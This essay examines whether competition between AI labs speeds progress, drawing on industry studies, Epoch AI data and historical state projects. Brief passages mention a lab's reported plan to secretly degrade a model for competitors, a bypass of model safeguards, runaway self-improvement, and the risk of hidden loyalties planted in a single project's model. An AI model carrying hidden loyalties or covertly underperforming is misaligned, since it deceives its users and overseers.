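Studies of a single industry can measure innovation more directly than by counting patents. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. They used data on prices, sales, costs and performance from 1993 to 2004 to estimate what customers wanted and how productive each company's research was. They then simulated the market as if AMD had never existed.

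Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but prices would have been about 50% higher, and consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off despite the better chips. Intel alone would have invested about $1.7 billion a quarter, twice what the two companies invested together, so doubling investment would have sped up progress only slightly.

Intel would have had reason to innovate even without a rival, because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of people buying a PC were replacing an old one, so Intel needed new chips good enough to persuade them to upgrade. As a monopolist, it could have charged more for those chips. AMD's presence kept prices down, which reduced the return on research.

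Goettler and Gordon found several conditions that would reverse the result:

- If enough customers were buying their first computer, a monopolist could sell to them without improving its chips as quickly, and two companies would innovate faster.
- Two companies would also innovate faster if customers cared a great deal about quality and little about price.
- The ease of copying mattered too. If two equally capable companies learned from each other to a moderate extent, they could innovate up to 11% faster than a monopolist. If copying was too easy, getting ahead was worth less. If it was impossible, one company eventually fell behind and gave up, and the leader then slowed down.

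AI meets the first condition because its market is growing quickly. It partly meets the second because many business customers pay several times more for better models. But labs learn a lot from one another, perhaps too much for rivalry to speed up innovation as much as it could. The Intel result is therefore poor evidence that a single AI lab would innovate faster than competing labs, though it disproves the general claim that a company without a rival has no reason to innovate.

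The simulation also illustrates that the best outcome for firms can differ from the best outcome for society. A planner seeking the greatest total benefit would have spent eight times as much on research as Intel and AMD did, and processors would have improved 45% faster. Intel would have invested less than was best for society with or without a competitor.

### Newcomers and mergers in hard disks

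The hard disk industry provides better evidence for Arrow's replacement effect. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied why established manufacturers were slower than newcomers to introduce a new generation of drives, using data from 1981 to 1998. Igami estimated that at least 51% of the delay occurred because new drives would have taken sales from the drives these companies already made. Their lower costs and strong reason to keep newcomers out should otherwise have led them to move first.

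Igami and Uetake (2016) examined the following two decades, when mergers reduced about a dozen hard disk makers to three. They found that innovation rose with the number of competitors up to a point and then levelled off. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, a later version of the paper found that going from one company to two and from two to three increased innovation, but the effect of adding more was unclear. The original draft recommended blocking mergers once there were five or fewer companies, while the later version supported a threshold of three. If AI is similar, preventing a monopoly matters much more than having ten frontier labs instead of five.

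Competition can increase innovation across an industry even when existing firms innovate less. In a study of car makers that Griffith and Van Reenen describe, existing companies innovated less after a new one entered, but the newcomer's innovation more than made up for the decline. Looking only at the existing companies would have made competition appear to reduce innovation.

The US Navy runs research contests in which it, as the buyer, decides how many competitors to fund. It pays several small companies to study a problem, then pays some of them to build prototypes, and gives a production contract to at most one. Bhattacharya (2021), also in Griffith and Van Reenen's review, estimated that funding more companies at the prototype stage would improve the resulting technology and benefit society. He argues that the Navy funds fewer because it puts more weight on controlling its costs.

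### Faster but worse

Speed is less valuable if rivals achieve it by doing worse work. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), studied structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists want to publish first, and they deposit their results in a public database with objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists worked out their structures sooner but less accurately.

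Competition was probably responsible for at least part of the lower quality of work on important proteins, because the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to worry about publishing first. Important proteins might also be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality too. The first success ends a patent race, but an inaccurate protein structure may need more work before other scientists can rely on it, so the date of the first result can exaggerate how much time the race saved.

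## How much of AI's speed comes from the race

AI might have advanced quickly even without rival labs, since chips were getting cheaper and researchers were finding better methods anyway. Estimating how much the race added requires examining how rivalry changes each input to progress.

### What AI progress is made of

Developers improve their models by using more compute, finding better algorithms, collecting better data and hiring skilled people. AI models now also do some of the research. Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into one measure called effective compute. If a lab doubles its compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold.

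In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI published three estimates of how fast these inputs had been growing. Sevilla and Roldán found that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ho and colleagues found that each year, better algorithms roughly tripled what language-model developers could achieve with the same compute. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs rose about 2.4-fold a year, so better chips and longer runs account for the rest of the growth in compute.

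If each year compute grew 4.5-fold and better algorithms tripled its effect, effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year. Performance tends to improve by roughly the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical cases in which labs had no rivals and spent less.

| Growth in training budgets | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time to make four years' actual progress |
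|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year (actual) | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 4.0 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 8.4-fold | 4.9 years |
| None | 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 6.0 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.6 years |
| None | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 8.8 years |

If training budgets had never grown but algorithms had kept improving at the same rate, progress would have slowed by only a third. But labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which also cost money, so the last two rows may be more realistic. The calculation also covers only training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing to work out an answer.

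### What rivalry does to the inputs

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve customers. Most of the other $5 billion went to experiments and other research, and a much smaller part went to the final training of the models OpenAI released.

The most visible duplication, several labs training similar models, is therefore probably not the most expensive. Labs may waste more by repeating one another's failed experiments, which they rarely publish. Rivalry has also made them more secretive. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

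Labs also have to split their compute between research and customers. A lab that cuts its prices to match a competitor may attract so many users that it has to run fewer experiments, though the revenue can pay for more research later. Better equipment has eased this conflict. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

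When labs bid against each other for researchers, at first they mostly move people between labs. High pay can draw mathematicians and physicists into AI over several years, but it can't produce many more experts by next month. Researchers who change jobs also take what they know with them, which undoes some of the labs' secrecy. Labs may duplicate data work too, when two of them pay experts to write much the same practice problems.

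Rivalry can also lead a lab to release models sooner without helping it make better ones. Suppose that over two years, a lab cuts the time it spends testing and refining each finished model from seven months to three. The public then sees 28 months of progress in 24 months, so AI seems to improve 17% faster. Once the wait stops shrinking, the apparent pace returns to its earlier rate.

### Before the current race

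In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition system, on two gaming chips in under a week. AlexNet won an academic contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Over the following decade, the amount of compute used for leading models grew very quickly, long before anyone spent billions of dollars on compute.

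This is good evidence that AI could advance quickly without a commercial race on today's scale, but weaker evidence that the same growth could have continued without one. A research manager can approve ten times as much computing when the first experiment cost a few thousand dollars, but after a $1 billion experiment, the same increase needs investors who expect an enormous return. There was also some rivalry during this period. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for the AlexNet team, and OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would dominate AI.

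The transformer is a better example of what a company does without a close rival. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and by 2019 the company was using it to improve search results. In January 2020 Google described a capable chatbot, Meena, but didn't release it. Two of the engineers behind it left and founded Character.AI. Meanwhile OpenAI, then much smaller than Google, used the published design to build its GPT models.

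Google had reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce clicks on search advertisements, and one that said something false or offensive could damage the company's reputation. But nobody could have built ChatGPT in 2017, because it depended on much larger models, better chips and methods of training models on people's ratings of their answers, all of which took years to develop. More competition could therefore have shortened only part of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

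### The responses to ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, and soon merged its two main AI labs. Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has since grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. Rivals clearly reacted to ChatGPT, but it had also revealed a huge market, which alone was a reason to buy more chips.

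The best available AI model hardly improved in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining many benchmarks. The first model to score higher was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, with 126.5, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the race that followed ChatGPT can have affected only GPT-4's final testing and release. The lack of improvement doesn't prove that the race had no effect, because data centres take a year or two to build and several labs were still catching up.

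The Chinese lab DeepSeek caused a similar shock in January 2025 with its reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI had introduced the first ones only four months earlier. R1 came close to OpenAI's best, and anyone could download it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

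In December, OpenAI announced that it would launch its next reasoning model, o3-mini, around the end of January. It did so 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, so the timing doesn't show that R1 rushed the launch. DeepSeek had also published its method, which other labs could use whether or not they felt threatened. Epoch AI finds that a straight line fits the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026, with no sign that progress sped up after R1, but this test is weak because only two of those records came before R1.

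### The pace since 2024

Since September 2024, record scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Using a longer series, whose early scores are less reliable, Epoch AI finds that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to 15. For scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

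A new method explains when AI progress sped up better than rivalry does. The current race began in November 2022, but progress didn't speed up until at least 17 months later. Models without reasoning kept improving slowly even while labs competed hard and spent much more. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes.

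Rivalry could still have contributed. It may have led labs to look for new methods sooner, and data centres that companies ordered in 2023 would have opened at about the right time to help. Labs probably also moved their best people to reasoning models once they saw the results, which would have slowed progress on the older kind.

The leading labs were nearly level in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, soon after Google's Gemini 4 models had set the standard, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, then reported that Astra roughly tied it.

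That score is well above the 168 that Epoch AI's trend predicted for the week, and at the top of its 90% range. But Epoch AI revises old scores as new test results come in. It raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, from 166 in September to 169 in November. About half of Fable 5.2's apparent lead over the trend may therefore come from revisions, so that lead isn't yet good evidence of another acceleration.

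Which model is ahead also depends on the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, but that the top models all scored 62 when Fable 5.2 ran one setting lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK explains that this comparison used all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2, which ran at its most expensive setting.

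OpenAI also cut Astra's price by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices Anthropic had begun charging for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. The labs were evidently watching each other's prices, and perhaps each other's release dates. But no lab can develop a frontier model in eight days, so the close timing is weak evidence of whether rivalry made either model better.

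### How followers keep up

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to estimate how far leading open-weight models trailed closed ones, measured as the time since a closed model first scored higher.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
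| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

These lags are rough, since the margin of error in Kimi K3's score alone allows for a lag of anywhere from three to seven months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

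Followers can move quickly partly because they learn from the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers or finding good solutions by trial and error. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, because the stronger model can't demonstrate skills it doesn't have.

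Knowledge also spreads through published papers, open weights and people who change jobs. Even a secretive lab's product launches reveal what can be built. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other labs knew the approach was worth funding.

Spillovers like these speed up the followers but can reduce the leader's reward. Suppose a new model costs $6 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. With a nine-month lead, the lab makes a profit of $3 billion. If distillation shortens the lead to five months, the lab loses $1 billion and might not develop the model at all. But if not developing it would cost the lab $2 billion of profit from existing customers, it should still develop the model. Copying therefore discourages a lab that is comfortably ahead more than one that is afraid of falling behind.

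Anthropic has tried to protect its lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes filters that check requests for signs of distillation or dangerous use and send suspicious ones to an older model. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, Anthropic had also planned to secretly make Fable 5 perform worse for people using it to develop competing AI, but backed away. If AI becomes one of the main tools for AI research, such restrictions could slow a lab's competitors much more than keeping a paper private does.

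### Are the models converging?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied whether competition makes models more alike. They used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's rating lead fell by 53% over the tenth-ranked model, 61% over the 20th, and 66% over the 50th.

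The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't just the result of top labs releasing more models. Developers tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. If a lab's gap to its best rival was 10 points larger in one category, such as coding, its next release typically gained 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

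The labs' models still had different strengths. Anthropic's, for example, did consistently worse in the general English category than their overall ratings would suggest, while Cohere's did better in creative writing. The labs' work therefore seems less duplicated than the rankings alone imply, because customers get some variety from the parallel spending.

Convergence isn't evidence that competition made the best models better, because followers would also close the gap if the leader slowed down, copying became easier, or voters could no longer tell two good answers apart. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate because competition and model development change together. The ratings are also consistent with the lag of several months on Epoch AI's index, which includes much harder tasks than most people bring to a chatbot.

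### When AI does the research

AI's contribution to research may change how rivalry affects progress. The Faster, Please! article *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites Anthropic's finding that its engineers ship about eight times as much code each quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also reports that an AI agent cut the training time of a small model by 18% without help from the model's creator, Andrej Karpathy. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. The increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, but a lab with a better model probably now has an advantage in developing the next one.

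Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates when this feedback would keep strengthening itself. The answer depends on

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how strongly a better model could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above one, each improvement leads to a bigger improvement in the next round, while below one the effect fades. In the basic model, spending more makes progress faster but doesn't change *R*.

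Sharing can let two labs sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either lab leads to another 0.7 units there in the next round and 0.1 at its rival. Starting from one unit, the total across both labs falls to 0.8 and then 0.64, so the effect dies out. If the labs share more and the rival gains 0.4 units instead, the total rises to 1.1 and then 1.21.

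Burtsev simulated three ways of organising research. Superintelligence here means AI that performs far better than the human-level AI that precedes it.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Time to human-level AI | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
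| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 years | 4.4 years |

In Burtsev's model, global competition reaches human-level AI first, but the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence about ten months earlier. He chose the effort levels, delays and amounts of sharing to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from data. He gave global competition 50% more effort than the open ecosystem, so its early lead comes largely from that assumption. The dates also mean little, because he set the timescale so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback.

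The simulation is more useful for showing that a race may increase effort but reduce sharing, and that sharing matters more once AI does much of the research. It can't show how much speed the race adds, because the open ecosystem also consists of competing developers. The fastest result also isn't necessarily the best, since 2.8 years would leave less time than 4.4 to learn how to control such systems.

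### The missing comparison

Researchers would normally measure the effect of competition by comparing companies that face rivals with similar companies that don't. Every frontier lab faces much the same rivals and learns from them, so there are no labs without rivals to use as a comparison. Progress also attracts competitors, so many labs and rapid progress could occur together even if the labs had no effect on one another.

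An interruption at one lab might serve as a natural experiment. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos after the US government objected that there was a way to bypass their safeguards. If rivals had then delayed their own models, that would suggest pressure from Anthropic had been hurrying them. But a short absence could only affect launch dates, because labs commit to training runs and data centres much further ahead. Records of why boards approved particular budgets would be better evidence, but labs don't publish them.

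Some parts of the argument that AI progress needs rivalry have much better evidence than others. The evidence that rivals affect prices and release timing is fairly strong, because companies react within days or weeks and executives sometimes explain why. Rivalry plausibly raised budgets too, but demand was growing at the same time and nobody has separated the two effects. The evidence that rivalry made capabilities improve faster is weak, since the one clear acceleration came with a new method. Much of the technology existed before the spending began, so it is hard to argue that nobody would have built it without rivalry.

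If the imagined worlds in the first table cover the plausible range, developers without a race would have needed roughly five to nine years to match the progress of the four years since ChatGPT. The lower figure is more likely if cheaper chips and published research would have kept algorithms improving anyway. The higher figure assumes that budgets would have stopped growing altogether, which is hard to believe once ChatGPT had shown how many people would use the product.

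## Building large technologies without a commercial race

Even if competition between companies sped up AI progress, AI might have advanced without it. Governments, a regulated monopoly and groups of countries have built expensive technologies without companies racing to sell them. Most of these projects still had a rival, often another country.

| Project | Who paid | Who set the goal | How long it took | Rival |
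|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | The president and the army | 3.5 years from tentative approval to a tested bomb | Germany, as scientists feared |
| Apollo | US government | The president and Congress | 8 years from funding to the first landing | Soviet Union |
| Transistor | Bell's telephone customers | Bell's research managers | About 2.5 years from the start of the research group | A few other research groups |
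| CERN's largest accelerator | Member countries | Physicists, with those countries' approval | 18 years from approval to its main discovery | An American laboratory |
| SEMATECH | 14 chip companies and the US government | The companies | About 5 years to its first manufacturing target | Japanese chipmakers |
| Human Genome Project | Governments and a charity | Scientists and their funders | 13 years | None until 1998, then Celera |

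### State projects with foreign rivals

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate, which covered spending only to 1944, was about $148 million. The companies that did much of the work were not competing for a large financial reward. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

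The Manhattan Project's managers didn't know which method would work, so they paid for several at once. They produced two bomb fuels, uranium and plutonium, at separate sites. In 1944 scientists found that the simplest bomb design would fail with plutonium, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised to develop a harder design while work on the uranium bomb continued. Rival labs also protect against the failure of any one method, but here one organisation paid for all the attempts and could move people between them. The project was much worse at correcting policy mistakes. Congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited money in February 1944 while knowing hardly anything about the project.

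Scientists proposed speeding up atomic research because they feared that Germany was building a bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the American bomb project continued at full speed. Fear of a rival therefore better explains why the project started than why it continued.

Apollo had a real rival in the Soviet Union. Congress funded the programme in 1961, after the Soviets put the first person into space, and Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969. Apollo itself cost $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* gives a much higher figure, $288 billion in 2019 dollars, partly because it includes the robotic and Gemini missions that prepared for Apollo and partly because it uses a price index for space projects.

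NASA corrected some errors in the Apollo programme through internal argument. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre, bypassed his superiors to argue for sending a small separate craft down to the Moon's surface, and NASA adopted the plan in 1962. But NASA redesigned the main spacecraft only after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, and no Apollo crew flew for 21 months after the fire. The Soviet Union let several design bureaus compete for its Moon programme, which divided its money and expertise, and its Moon rocket failed on all four launches.

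Neither American project had a commercial rival, so both are good evidence that a large technology can be built without a market race, though not that it can be built without any race at all.

They were also much smaller than the AI build-out. Each peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP, whereas Goldman Sachs puts American AI investment in 2026 at a little under 2%. Even if a third of that is excessive, as in the BIS model's baseline, the rest is more than three times Apollo's peak share. No government has paid that much for a single technology in peacetime. Still, a public project started in 2015 could have begun with far less money, as the labs did.

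The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. That research cost $118 billion over 35 years, and people generally consider it less successful. Manhattan and Apollo each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell commercially. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. AI is more like energy research, because people want it for thousands of purposes and most of its customers are private.

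### Bell Labs and its patents

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Regulators let AT&T recover research costs through telephone bills. If a monopoly with 50 million customers spends $100 million a year on research, it can charge each customer $2 more a year and earn the same profit whether or not the research succeeds. Managers could therefore pay for work that might take decades to become useful.

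In 1945 Bell Labs set up a group to study materials such as silicon and germanium, hoping to replace the fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches in the telephone network. By December 1947 the group had made a working transistor. Two physicists in Paris independently made a similar device in 1948, so without Bell Labs the transistor would probably have arrived only a little later.

AT&T was less free to exploit the transistor than most monopolies would have been. The US government had sued it in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. From 1952, AT&T licensed the transistor to other companies for an advance payment of $25,000. In 1956 it settled the lawsuit with a consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides, which required it to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of most other businesses.

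Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the overall increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

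There was no effect in telecommunications, probably because Bell's telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factories. Newcomers could use Bell's patents but had trouble finding buyers. Opening a dominant AI lab's research might similarly do little for companies that can't get compute or reach customers.

Bell Labs is the best example of important research without much competition. But its managers had to be right about which research to fund, and AT&T could be slow to use the results. Bell engineers proposed a cellular telephone network in 1947, and the first commercial US service opened in 1983, though regulators caused much of that delay.

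### Laboratories with several owners

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Member countries pay in proportion to their national income, which keeps the budget steady. The United States began building a larger accelerator alone, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the country had spent about $2 billion on it.

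CERN approved its own large accelerator in 1994 and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Two teams, each with thousands of members, built different detectors and analysed their data independently, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. A shared project can therefore have some rivalry without paying for two accelerators. The American laboratory Fermilab was also looking for the Higgs boson until it closed its main accelerator in 2011, but it had too little money to lead the search.

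SEMATECH's members shared research while they continued to compete. Fourteen American chipmakers founded it in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their customers. Until the mid-1990s, the US government paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. The consortium first planned to develop manufacturing methods for its members, then put more effort into improving the American companies that supplied their equipment. Members that disliked its direction could leave, as LSI Logic and Micron did in the early 1990s.

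Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), estimated that membership in SEMATECH led companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. This suggests that SEMATECH reduced duplicate research, though the companies might also have cut some useful work. American chipmakers regained their lead in the early 1990s, but Japan's recession and Intel's success with processors also helped.

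### Did Celera speed up the human genome?

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a plan to read all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new commercial rival, soon named Celera, would do it in three years for a tenth of the cost.

| Date | Public project's target for a rough draft | Public project's target for the finished sequence |
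|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | End of 2003 |
| Actual | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded part of the public project, increased its contribution. Within five months, the project had moved its deadline up by two years. Celera therefore probably brought the rough draft forward by at least a year. Its effect on the finished sequence is less certain. Celera's sister company began selling faster sequencing machines to both sides at about the same time, so the public project might have beaten its original 2005 deadline anyway.

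The draft was also much less useful than the finished sequence. It had about 150,000 gaps, while the finished sequence of 2003 had fewer than 400. Celera also relied on the public project, whose free data it added to its own. Without the public work, Celera would have needed more time and money.

Celera paid for its research by selling access to the results. Companies had to negotiate a licence to use genes that Celera had read first, until the public project read the same genes and published them, which took at most two years. Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), compared these genes with others that were free from the start. Celera's genes led to 20–30% less later research and product development, and the gap persisted after everybody could use them freely. (In 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that ordinary gene patents had no such effect on average,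 so the terms of Celera's contracts may have mattered.)

Even so, Celera's entry could have been worthwhile. Its rights covered about 1,700 of the roughly 28,000 genes Williams studied, or 6%. If all genes were equally valuable, and Celera's rights permanently removed a quarter of the benefit of the genes they covered, society would have lost about 1.5% of the total benefit. At an interest rate of 5%, getting the whole benefit about four months earlier would make up for that. This estimate leaves out the cost of the duplicated work and holds only if the finished sequence, not just the draft, arrived sooner.

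The genome project is good evidence that a rival can speed up work that is already well defined. Both sides knew what they had to produce and roughly how to do it. The project is weaker evidence on whether Celera would have helped in 1990, when the machines were too slow and no investor was likely to pay for better ones.

### What governments are funding in 2026

People often propose a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five versions of the idea and finds no agreement on what such an organisation should do.

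Seven European countries announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on December 2, 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory owned by a public consortium that pools the countries' computing. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering help. The laboratory is due to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

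The private share comes to €160 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent per day in the third quarter of 2026. The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need 23 megawatts, about a ninth of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a typical training campus.

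EFAI could not train a frontier model on that budget. Its founders instead want to fund research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors, such as work on models that predict how physical scenes will change. They haven't yet decided the most important rule, which is the terms on which others may use the results. Celera's example suggests that even short-lived restrictions on use could do harm.

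The European Union is also supporting seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, with €10 billion of public money. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the competition for contracts closed in November and that winners are due in early 2027. The European Commission describes the centres as privately led, so the subsidies add competitors to the race rather than replacing it.

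The U.S. Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year.

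The Energy Department's Genesis Mission mostly helps scientists use AI that companies have already built, though officials have compared it with the Manhattan Project. A July demonstration of its online platform, described in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, showed researchers choosing a frontier model and starting work without a separate purchase. The mission's partners include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

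Genesis also lacks Apollo's budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that industry has committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The total is a little over 1% of one year's American AI investment. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work in three offices at about $468 million. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits Apollo's success partly to having enough money early, when engineers had the hardest problems to solve.

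### One project for a country, or for several

A single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would replace the race, at least within one country. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively rejected the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). No government had adopted such a plan by early December 2026.

Money is the easiest test for a single national project to pass if it takes over what the labs already have. Suppose three equal labs pooled their chips, tripling the compute available for each training run. Epoch AI's estimates implied that effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, pooling would give the project a one-time lead of about five months. The project would lose that lead in about four years if extra bureaucracy slowed progress by 10%, or in 17 months if it slowed progress by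 30%. The labs would also share their secrets and stop repeating one another's experiments, which could increase the lead. But if investors left when the commercial prize disappeared, taxpayers would have to pay for the next data centres.

Talent would be harder to keep. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, whom a secret government project might not accept, and others hold company shares that could make them rich. The Manhattan Project recruited people who believed they were helping to win a war. CERN attracts physicists because nobody else has its accelerator, and a single AI project with most of the country's chips would have a similar appeal. Genesis can already draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*), but few of them have trained a frontier model.

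A single project would also have to choose its own technical direction. It could pursue several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but its managers would be under pressure to devote most of their computer chips to one method, especially if they were confident that making models larger would be enough.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. A lab with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, which gives everybody else access to them. A single project could keep its best model for itself, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover whether somebody had given the model hidden loyalties. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the government could forbid it to lobby politicians, but these would be policies that a powerful project might later persuade the government to drop. Forethought's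 *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI progress became extremely fast, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened to the rest of the world.

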